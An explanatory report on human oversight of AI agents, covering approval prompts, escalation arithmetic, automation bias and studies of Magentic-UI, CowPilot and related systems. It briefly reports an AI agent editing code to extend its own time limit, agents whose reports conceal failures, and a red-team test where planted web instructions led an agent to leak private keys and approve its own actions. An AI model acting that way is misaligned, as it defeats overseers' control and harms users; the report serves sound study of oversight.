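# Human review of AI agents: when it catches errors and how ethics assessments require it

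## What human review of an AI agent is and what it has to achieve

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a database. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent opens websites, runs commands, sends messages and spends money, and each step builds on the results of earlier ones. Human review means that a person approves, corrects or checks what the agent does, and developers, employers and lawmakers all rely on it as a safeguard. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, find that vendors' guidance, consultants' advice and the European Union's AI Act all recommend human review, but they object that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. To be effective, review has to prevent at least some errors, such as wrong payments or deleted files, that would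 have happened without it.

### Where a person can step in

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, counts booking travel among the open-ended tasks that AI agents can complete with minimal human oversight, according to WiredGov's *New ICO ‘Tech Futures’ report on agentic AI*. Suppose a traveller in London asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon on "3/5" and a hotel for the week. She means 3 May, but the agent reads the date in the American format, as 5 March, and books the flight and hotel to match. No website returns an error, because 5 March is a valid date. This is a silent defect, an error that passes the available checks and gives the reviewer no outward sign of failure.

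She has several chances to catch the error. If the agent shows a plan before it starts, she can take a few seconds to edit the line about flights on 5 March. Later she may get an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one proposed action before the agent takes it, in this case the payment. The prompt probably shows the date too, among details such as the fare and the baggage rules. She can also interrupt the agent while it works if she is watching. After it finishes, she can check the result, which still helps if the fare allows cancellation. Weeks later, somebody can audit the trace, the record of the agent's plan, actions and stated reasons, and discover that the agent gets every ambiguous date wrong. That is too late to help her, but it may prevent the same error for other travellers.

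Mistakes are easiest to correct at the planning stage, but a plan doesn't show everything that can go wrong, such as a fee that first appears at checkout. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list an agent's possible action sequences and failures in advance, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. They also argue that reviewing only the finished output misses errors. The remaining option is to review the steps in between, but there are far too many for a person to read.

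The usual answer is escalation, which means sending selected actions or cases to a person while the rest proceed automatically. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, proposes selecting them by reversibility, scope, confidence, cost and novelty. Under this scheme, deleting files, sending emails and making purchases always need approval, while reading files and searching the web generally do not. The reversibility and cost criteria would send the Lisbon payment to the traveller for approval, but the confidence criterion would not, since the agent may not register "3/5" as doubtful.

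With a human in the loop, the system cannot complete a given step until a person has acted on it. If an agent needs a person's approval to pay for a ticket, for example, it books nothing while she is at lunch. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so the agent would buy the ticket while she was away. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a required approval to a gate and a power to intervene to a switch. It places the boundary between a computer that acts if the human approves and one that gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. A message such as "paying in ten minutes unless you object" is therefore a switch, even though it looks a lot like an approval prompt.

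Baum and Laux argue that requiring a person to approve every output is not inherently safer than having an overseer who can intervene. In their account, an overseer stands outside the process, prepared and able to step in and reduce risk substantially, while a person who must click "approve" for every output can become one more component of the process. They propose this as a way to use the terms, and much writing on AI uses "human in the loop" for both arrangements. Whichever terms are used, a mandatory click shows only that someone clicked, not that they reviewed the output.

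### What the reviewer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) on human oversight of automated decisions. The paper defines oversight as effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, chiefly by preventing or mitigating harm. It takes its list of necessary conditions from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which derives them from the aim of reducing risk. A person can avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, she knows about the risk and the action, she is in a fit state to carry the action out, and she wants to. The EDPS restates these conditions as means to intervene, access to relevant information, agency, and intentions that fit the role. It separately lists time,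 training and expertise as things organisations should provide.

A person reviewing an agent needs information, competence, time and authority. Human involvement is meaningful when the reviewer has enough of all four to change the outcome. A prompt that reads "Confirm payment of £412?" leaves out the one fact the traveller needs. A competent reviewer knows both the subject and how the system tends to fail, which is why the EDPS wants training to include real cases of failure. Authority has to exist in practice, because an operator who expects trouble for overriding the system will hesitate even if the job description allows it.

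Poland's public employment service fell short on every count. According to the EDPS, between 2014 and 2019 it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had formal power to override the result, but they had excessive workloads, insufficient training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and the form of the outputs made their accuracy hard to judge. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

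Even a reviewer with all four can lack the will to check carefully. Under Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments from 2016 to 2019, employees were formally responsible for validating debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. The EDPS classifies this as a case of unfitting intentions, though the intentions were mostly those of management.

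Giving reviewers more information does not always help, because much of what they read about an agent's work comes from the agent itself. Mitchell and colleagues cite work showing that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions and that its reports can conceal failures. Similarly, the EDPS says that a coherent explanation of a wrong output can make that output seem more credible.

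### The arithmetic of review

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into monitoring, deciding and intervening. A reviewer can fail at any of these, so a useful measure has to cover them all. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong or dangerous items that a reviewer notices and stops or corrects. A false stop is a correct action or output that she wrongly rejects, and *f* is the share of correct items that meet this fate. If an agent takes *N* actions and a share *e* of them is wrong, then:

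- errors caught = *N* · *e* · *d*
- errors that survive = *N* · *e* · (1 − *d*)
- false stops = *N* · (1 − *e*) · *f*

In an invented case, an agent takes 1,000 actions, 2% of them wrong, and its reviewer has a detection rate of 40% and a false-stop rate of 5%. She catches 8 of the 20 wrong actions and lets 12 through, and she also stops 49 of the 980 correct ones. Although she is eight times as likely to stop a wrong action as a correct one, 49 of her 57 interventions are mistakes, because correct actions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1.

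Whether that is worth having depends on prices. Write *h* for the harm that one error does if it survives, *c* for the cost of reviewing one action and *s* for the cost of one false stop. Review pays when the harm avoided exceeds both costs together:

*e* · *d* · *h* > *c* + (1 − *e*) · *f* · *s*

If a review costs £1 and a false stop £5, reviewing all 1,000 actions costs £1,000 plus £245 for false stops. Review is then worth the money only if the 8 errors it catches would have cost more than about £156 each on average. A wrong flight could plausibly cost that much, unlike a badly named file. The relative harm of false alarms and missed errors also varies by field. The EDPS contrasts a bank that flags a legitimate transaction as fraud, which annoys a customer, with a missed breast cancer.

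The same calculation shows why escalation is appealing. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 actions are recognisably risky, those 100 contain 15 of the 20 errors, and the reviewer's rates stay the same.

| | All 1,000 actions | The 100 risky ones | The other 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Errors caught | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| False stops (on average) | 49 | about 4 | about 45 |
| Cost of review and false stops | £1,245 | about £121 | about £1,124 |
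| Harm per error at which review breaks even | about £156 | about £20 | about £562 |

Reviewing only the risky tenth of actions catches three quarters of the errors that full review catches, at about a tenth of the cost. Reviewing the other 900 actions catches two more errors, at about £562 each. The calculation leaves out the cost of repairing the errors caught. It also assumes that all errors do equal harm and that someone can tell in advance which actions are risky. The result depends mostly on that last assumption, and silent defects are the obvious reason it could be wrong.

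### Why detection rates fall

A reviewer's detection rate can vary. One thing that lowers it is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output more than its accuracy warrants, which the EU's AI Act mentions by name. The EDPS describes an experiment, published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested classifications from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and this affected experienced radiologists too. One remedy the EDPS discusses is to have reviewers record their judgement before they see the system's answer. This suits a mammogram better than a late step in a long agent run, where the reviewer may have no independent judgement to record.

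Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as approval prompts accumulate. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve prompt after prompt to keep the agent moving and stop paying close attention to what they approve. In the arithmetic, raising *N* then lowers *d*, so when a company adds prompts for safety, reviewers may become less likely to catch errors in the prompts that matter.

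Review also becomes less effective when errors are rare, because, as the EDPS notes, vigilance declines when a system seldom fails visibly. If the invented agent improves from 2% wrong to 1%, and the reviewer's detection rate drops from 40% to 20% because she sees fewer errors, the number of errors she misses still falls from 12 to 8. But she now catches 2 errors instead of 8 and her review costs the same, so it is much harder to justify.

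In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why this sort of job goes badly, drawing mainly on process-plant control rooms, with some examples from flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skills that deteriorate without use, and knowledge that people retrieve well only if they use it often. It also requires an up-to-date understanding of the plant's state. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to build this understanding, whereas an operator who has to take over suddenly acts on minimal information.

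Human monitoring fails as well. Drawing on vigilance studies, Bainbridge concluded that people can keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer was given the job because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is also unclear by what standard the operator can check them. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

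Not all of this carries over to agents. An agent can wait for hours at a payment prompt, unlike an aircraft in flight. The loss of practice probably does carry over, because someone who has not booked a trip or written a program for two years is a worse judge of how an agent does it. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to agents in this way. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as a plan unfolds. This is a fair explanation of why the task is harder, but it does not establish how fast the skill decays. Part of the evidence consists of users' own reports and of findings that Mitchell and colleagues themselves call initial.

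To measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, an organisation has to know which recommendations are wrong, and the simplest way to know is to plant errors. The approval rate alone does not distinguish good reviewers from bad ones. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. If 5% of such recommendations were wrong, a perfect reviewer would agree 95% of the time, but so would one who rejected 5% of recommendations at random. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists error detection rate alongside override frequency as a measure of oversight, and recommends regularly planting anomalies where this does not harm operators' performance or affect individuals.

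Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate, because operators would then stop trusting the system. X-ray screening can avoid this problem. Software inserts fictional threat items at unpredictable intervals and gives the screener immediate feedback on each hit or miss, so the screener can tell a test from a fault.

### Why the decision about oversight comes first

A use-case assessment is a structured review of one intended use of AI that rates its risks and sets safeguards, often including human oversight. It looks at a specific use because the same agent might book holidays unattended but need human approval before stopping somebody's benefits. It has to be done before the system runs, since the approval step must be built into the software and enough reviewers must be hired and trained for the expected number of actions. The EDPS points out that checking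 a sample of decisions afterwards can come too late for the people already harmed. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's framework has organisations limit an agent's powers upfront and define the checkpoints that need human approval. Sterz and colleagues also report a call for evidence that people can oversee a system before any rule requires them to do it. The assessment must also be able to conclude that the agent should not be used. Review catches the most errors when the agent makes the most, but many still get through: at an error rate of 20%, the invented reviewer catches 80 errors in 1,000 actions and misses 120. The inequality compares review with no review, and only an assessment made beforehand can compare both with leaving the agent switched off. The EDPS's checklist says that a system that needs frequent human intervention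 to avoid harmful outcomes should not go into production until its owner has dealt with the risks.

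## Web and research agents that people help to plan and correct

The hypothetical reviewer in the arithmetic above could only approve or block an action. People who work alongside an agent can also point it to the right website, type in a password, or click a button it keeps missing. They catch errors, but they also add knowledge and skill that the agent lacks. The evidence for human involvement is strongest in this setting, although some of it is weaker than it appears from the headline numbers.

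### How Magentic-UI involves its user

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research that browses the web, writes and runs code, and handles files. The prototype is a team of agents that run on large language models. One agent, the Orchestrator, draws up a plan and assigns each step to a specialist, such as the WebSurfer, which operates a browser. The user is also part of the team, so the Orchestrator can assign steps to her.

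Work starts with joint planning. The Orchestrator asks a question if a request is unclear, then shows a plan as a list of steps in plain English. The user can rewrite the steps or ask for a new plan, and nothing runs until she accepts one. Suppose she wants a charger for her Surface laptop and the plan is to look on Amazon. Her request was clear, but the agent didn't know that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger. If she knows this, she can change that step before the search begins. However, Mozannar and colleagues often found the agent doing more within a step than the step's description entailed, so an accepted plan doesn't list everything the agent will do.

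While the agent is running, the user can pause it, take over its browser and then hand control back. The agent can also ask her for help, for instance when a product is out of stock or a website shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The designers wanted few interruptions, so they instructed the Orchestrator to try the other agents before asking her. They chose the wording of this instruction by trying the system out, because they had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile.

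Approval prompts come from a component called the action guard. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is labeled always irreversible, so the user has to approve it. Scrolling is labeled never irreversible, so it goes ahead without approval. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a separate language model judges whether to ask the user. This is escalation, with its usual weakness that the user never sees a prompt for a click the model misjudges as harmless.

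In the final check, the user can go through the agent's actions step by step or ask follow-up questions about the answer.

The team also tried 24 attacks on the system, including fake browser updates and web pages with instructions aimed at the agent. None worked under the default settings, which include the guard, a sealed-off computing environment and a browser without the user's logins. With these protections switched off in an experimental version, planted instructions got the agent to give away private keys, and even to log into its own web interface and approve its own actions. An approval prompt is therefore a safeguard only if the agent can't grant the approval itself. It is hard to tell how much the human approvals added, because several protections were active at once.

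### A benchmark with a simulated user

To measure how much human help improves an agent's accuracy, Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on GAIA, a set of questions with short, checkable answers that may require web searches, files or code to find. One question requires finding the ID number of an order of fungi in a botanical database, then working out the check digit that number would have if it were an ISBN. People answer 92% of GAIA questions correctly. Running on OpenAI's GPT-4o without human help, Magentic-UI answered 30.3% of 162 questions correctly.

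The researchers then added a simulated user, played by a second language model. They gave it no tools and instructed it to behave as a person would. It commented on plans, replied when the agent asked for help, and gave its own answer if the agent finished without one. They tried two versions. One was o4-mini, a stronger model than GPT-4o. The other was GPT-4o again, but with the plan that a human had written for solving each question.

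| Simulated user | Correct answers | Questions where the agent asked for help | Requests per such question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – | – |
| Stronger model (o4-mini) | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Same model with the human-written plan | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

The informed simulated user raised the success rate by 21.6 points, a relative gain of 71%. On 162 questions, that is about 35 more correct answers. The agent asked for help on only about 16 questions, so more than half of the gain must have come from other help, either the user's comments on the plan or answers that the user gave itself. The user gave the final answer on 18% of the questions, or about 29.

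Those 29 are a problem because the human-written plans often contained the answer. The researchers tuned the simulated user's instructions to make it guide the agent indirectly. They found that it gave the answer away in only 6% of the tasks where the agent produced the final answer, but this check doesn't cover the tasks where the simulated user answered. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from answers in the human-written plans.

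Switching the agents to the stronger model might have helped as much as letting them ask it for advice. Magentic-UI running entirely on o4-mini, with no user, scored 42.5% on GAIA's separate test questions, almost exactly what the GPT-4o agents achieved with o4-mini as their user. The two scores come from different questions, so the match could be a coincidence.

Mozannar and colleagues call their figures a lower bound on the value of human feedback, since a real user can step in at any moment and the simulated user could respond only when the agent asked. That claim seems too strong, because the simulated user read every plan without its attention lapsing and was given a worked solution.

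The team also watched 12 real people use the system for an hour. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out whether annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family money. Seven edited a plan to add their own preferences. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to a cart, though participants wanted a prompt before payment. One noticed that the agent was taking ticket prices from an unofficial site but carried on, saying "I'm just gonna trust it". Another noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and accepted five. Because neither person corrected the problem, neither case would count towards the detection rate. A sample of 12 is too small to show how common this is. Later user studies looked more closely at how people check the agent's work from Magentic-UI's trace.

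### Experiments with real people

Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CowPilot*, report a larger improvement, this time with humans. CowPilot is a browser extension that highlights the agent's next action, gives a reason for it and waits up to five seconds, then goes ahead unless the user objects. This puts the human on the loop, with what Baum and Laux would call a switch. The user can also pause the agent, do a few steps herself, then let it continue with a record of what she did.

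The test used 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built around working copies of websites such as shops and forums. GPT-4o completed 48% of the tasks alone and 95% with a person, while people working alone completed 89%. People working with GPT-4o took only 1.1 of the 7.5 steps per task, compared with 9.9 steps when they worked alone. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, completed only 4% of the tasks alone. With a person it completed 81%, which is less than people achieved alone, and the person still had to do nearly half of the steps.

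The humans in this study were three of the paper's authors, who knew the tool and presumably knew what its mistakes looked like. The gap between 95% and 89% is also less than two of the 27 tasks per person. The three often stepped in when the agent was repeating an action that had failed, or when it did something a person can see is wrong within seconds, such as opening the "Customers" tab to look for an order. The date error in the Lisbon booking would have been much harder to catch, because every click would have looked normal.

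In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) recruited 99 people with relevant expertise or a practical need for the work. In 150 sessions, participants worked with a GPT-4o agent to plan trips, analyse tables of data, or write the related-work section of an academic paper. The person and the agent shared a workspace, and either could edit it or send a message without waiting for a turn. Users preferred the joint result to a fully autonomous agent's result in 86% of cases for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related-work sections. The last figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 53% to 79%.

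A good travel plan depends on what the traveller likes. The collaborative agent had a chance to find this out, while the autonomous agent had only her initial request. This is an advantage of involving her, but it provides little evidence about whether she would catch an error.

Collaboration also had a drawback in simulated sessions that Shao and colleagues ran with GPT-4o as the user and a limit of 30 steps. In travel planning, the autonomous GPT-4o agent delivered a plan 87.3% of the time, with an average quality of 0.591 out of 1. The collaborative version that they later gave to real people delivered a plan only 73.5% of the time, with an average quality of 0.667. Those averages cover only delivered plans. If a missing plan counts as zero, the collaborative agent loses its advantage, scoring 0.49 against the autonomous agent's 0.52. It also loses its advantage in data analysis (0.39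 against 0.40), but keeps it in research surveys (0.64 against 0.56). Real participants always got a result because they kept working with the agent until it produced one.

The researchers reviewed the real sessions by hand and found communication failures in 65% of them. In some, the agent kept working without telling the user what it was doing, or gave an inadequate summary afterwards. In 40% of sessions, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by asking something the user had already answered. These failures are inconvenient, and they also hinder review, because a person who relies on a poor summary doesn't know what there is to correct.

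### When editing the plan does not help

The largest of these experiments, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), produced the least encouraging result. Its 248 online participants carried out six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, with an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model than GPT-4o. They were divided into four groups of about 60, depending on whether they could edit the assistant's plan before it ran, and whether the plan then ran automatically or they could correct or replace each action.

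Three of the six original plans had a flaw. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. The average calibration score was 0.50 or 0.51 in every group. Someone who trusted all six original plans without reading them would also score 0.50, and most people came close to doing that. Among those who couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan. Being able to edit made no significant difference to calibration on any of the three flawed plans. He and colleagues think plausible-looking plans misled people.

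Editing made the plans slightly worse on average, because people repaired some flaws but also damaged plans that had been fine. In one task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then exchange another 5,000 dollars for euros. The original plan put both transactions into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it dropped one of them. No one in the groups that couldn't edit the plan got a correct result, compared with 10% to 13% in the groups that could. Changing a correct plan into a wrong one is in effect a harmful false stop. In a task that involved setting an alarm clock, the original plan was correct, but success fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan and execution was automatic.

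Stepping in during execution did help with one task, a trip to Japan. The plan was right, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and participants could see the mismatch on the screen. Most still ended up with the wrong trip, but 22% or 23% got a correct result when they could correct the actions, compared with only 3% to 6% when execution was automatic.

Across all six tasks, the success rate was 54% for people who could not intervene and 56% for people who could intervene at both stages. The difference was not significant, and the second group found the work more demanding. Participants were paid crowdworkers doing invented errands, and the currency plan broke a formatting rule they had learned from a short tutorial. People with their own money at stake and some practice might do better. But practice may not be enough, since people in this study with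 more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the outcome was correct.

### Why the pair often does worse than one of them

A broader body of experiments helps to explain this mixture of results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and they yielded 370 comparisons. To put accuracy, error rates and quality scores on one scale, the analysis uses Hedges' *g*:

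*g* = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

with a small correction for sample size. A positive *g* means that the pair did better. The main comparison is with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

On average, people and AI together did worse than the stronger of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), so AI advice helped people.

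In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the result depended on that person knowing when to accept it. People sometimes rely on the AI too much or too little. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling which of its suggestions to trust. Adding the AI produced a gain when people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), while adding people produced a loss when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

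One experiment illustrates this, using the same design for several kinds of task. Its results for bird photographs and fake hotel reviews appear below, next to those from the web agents.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Web tasks with GPT-4o (Huq and colleagues) | 48% | 89% | 95% |
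| Web tasks with Llama 3.1 8B (Huq and colleagues) | 4% | 89% | 81% |
| GAIA with GPT-4o and an informed simulated user (Mozannar and colleagues) | 30% | 92% | 52% |

CowPilot with GPT-4o fits the pattern, since people were better than the agent and the pair beat both. The Llama result is an exception, and suggests that a sufficiently bad agent hinders the person working with it. Magentic-UI fails this test even with its informed user, because people working alone do far better than 52%. But they would have to do all the work, and the meta-analysis doesn't account for their time.

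The type of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, where they produce something open-ended such as a text or an image, the pair did somewhat better (*g* = 0.19). There were only 34 comparisons for creation tasks and the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks divide up more naturally, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and then the person chose between the two answers.

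Working with an agent can involve creation, such as drafting a travel plan together, and decisions, such as choosing between two options in an approval prompt. Human-AI combinations did worse on decision tasks. Adding an explanation or a confidence score to the AI's output made no significant difference in these experiments, so adding reasons to approval prompts may not improve people's decisions.

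Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers and again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few studies also tested the AI alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, and, unlike in the earlier analysis, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people alone. These are exploratory correlations. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact values deserve some caution.

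The experiments with web agents used GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on tasks where people often did much better than the agent. Newer agents are considerably stronger. If the pattern in the meta-analyses holds for them, then as agents get better, a person's corrections will more often make the result worse, unless the person knows something the agent doesn't.

### What experts notice in a biology laboratory

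*The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The lab's biologists and computer scientists turn ordinary lab work into repeatable tests for coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, to find out whether an agent can do a task using methods that scientists would accept as sound. The team examines the agents' outputs, traces and logs after a run rather than watching them continuously.

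Passi and Singh divide oversight into auditing after a run, real-time monitoring during it, and steering beforehand. Their example of auditing is a test in which an agent had to use videos of fruit flies to compare how fast the flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file whose values fell within the permitted margin, and at first the scientists thought it had succeeded. When they reviewed its method, they found that it had used one heavily labelled fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the true average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

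This is a silent defect that checking the answer would never have exposed. The reviewers had to know that biologists calculate per fly first, and why the variation between flies matters. They also had to read the record, which can be a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a run of Magentic-One, the predecessor of Magentic-UI, in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long. Passi and Singh consider asking the agent to explain itself a poor substitute for reading the log, for much the same reasons that Mitchell and colleagues give.

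Real-time monitoring adds time pressure to all this reading, so they argue for showing users a few informative signs rather than everything. In their example, an agent had to classify a fly's leg as on the ground or swinging through the air. The lead researcher first looks at a plot of the left and right front legs, which alternate when a fly walks. One line should rise as the other falls, and if it doesn't, he can see at a glance that something went wrong earlier. He then checks that the labels cover only periods when the fly is walking, because the same leg movement means something else when the fly is grooming.

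These checks still miss some errors. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so if an agent passes data between them carelessly, every label can shift by one video frame. The code still runs without an error, and the lines in the plot still alternate. The researcher worried about this because he knew how the data moved between programs, which the plot doesn't show. The example is only loosely one of monitoring, because he was explaining a plot to the fieldworkers and the laboratory had no live display of the agent's work. It shows what a useful display might contain, but nobody tested whether a person using one would catch a fault while an agent was running.

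Steering an agent includes setting its permissions and budget as well as giving it instructions. The laboratory debated how much of its method to write into the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, and a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. In one small experiment, the agent did a little worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt made the run more expensive. The supervisor objected that maximal prompts might give away the solution, so the test would no longer measure the agent's own competence.

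Outside a benchmark, it is fine to include the solution in the prompt. Telling the agent to average each fly separately might well have prevented the stand-in fly. But somebody has to think of that instruction beforehand, and scientists who have to specify every such detail save little work by delegating. Agents also don't always follow instructions. Passi and Singh recall that when the company Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist", an agent for automating research, some experiments ran past their time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

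Passi and Singh use these cases to argue that a human in the loop is not enough. Their requirements for useful intervention (knowledge of the agent, a view of its work and control over it) overlap with those of Sterz and colleagues. Builders of the systems they observed tended to provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and confirmation prompts, but to neglect the knowledge and visibility that make intervention useful. Adding a prompt is easier than designing a readable account of what an agent has done. Users may then get the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zones" for people in this position.

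Passi and Singh want builders to let users click on part of an output and see the steps behind it. They want organisations that deploy agents to decide who may halt a run, revoke an agent's access or demand a rerun, and to give those people the time and training to do it. The fieldwork supports this account of what good review takes, but it includes no detection rates, so it can't show how often review succeeds. Its reviewers were also specialists whose job was to examine agents. Most organisations would have to pay separately for that work, and Passi and Singh don't estimate the cost.

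## Checking a web agent's answer from its record of steps

Unlike the scientists in that laboratory, most people who use a web agent do something else while it works. They return to an answer and a trace of its steps, and have a few minutes to decide whether to believe the answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this with Magentic-UI. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology firm, all with some experience of AI agents.

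### Missed errors in everyday tasks

The first study seems to use the same hour-long sessions that Mozannar and colleagues described, since the tasks and quotations match. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted how often the person and the agent together reached a wrong result, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
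| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save all of a recipe site's tuna appetizers to an alphabetical file | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium | 12 | 10 |

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The trace listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. With the recipes, the agent usually failed to scroll through the appetizer section, although its heading was visible on the screen.

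The aquarium task shows how an unstated assumption gets past a reviewer. The family has two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and plans four visits in a year:

saving = 4 × (2 × adult ticket + ticket for the five-year-old + ticket for the two-year-old) − cost of the annual passes

The agent's most common fault, which occurred six times, was estimating the youth price when it couldn't find it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Each dollar of error in the estimate changes the result by four dollars, but the final figure doesn't show whether the price came from the ticket page or a guess.

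Ticket prices also varied from day to day. Three participants noticed this, and one wanted the agent to use the average price, another the highest, and the third the weekend price. Washington residents also have their own prices, but the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants noticed that assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Even then, the agent didn't get resident prices for both of them. If residents paid, say, $5 less per adult ticket, a Seattle family would save $40 less by buying passes than the agent calculated.

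The agent's assumption about residency apparently depended on the website's layout. It consistently treated the family as non-residents on the aquarium's site, where visitors have to tick a box to claim residency, but as residents on the Seattle Children's Museum's site, which lists all its prices on one page. A user could correct this immediately if she knew that the answer depended on where she lives. The researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had specified something else, so an unnoticed default can't by itself explain any of the ten wrong answers.

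Several participants looked mainly at the final result, or opened the trace only when something in the result seemed unlikely. This catches errors that are visible in the result, but not a guessed ticket price. Participants also found the trace tiresome to read and complained of repetitive text and screenshots. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents. The runs averaged 12.3 steps, of which a person needed only 3.1 on average to check the answer. The rest were steps such as scrolling, failed clicks and abandoned searches.

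### Three ways to shorten the trace

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three handmade summaries. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed what must be true for the answer to be right, rather than the agent's steps, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Below that it listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying museum membership doesn't want to bring guests.

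Participants imagined that they had set a task and returned to find it finished. Eight of them had taken part in the first study. They judged whether the answer was correct, and could reply that they didn't have enough information. Each display came with two wrong answers and one right one, all from runs on GPT-4o, and the full trace was always available. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

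| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 minutes |

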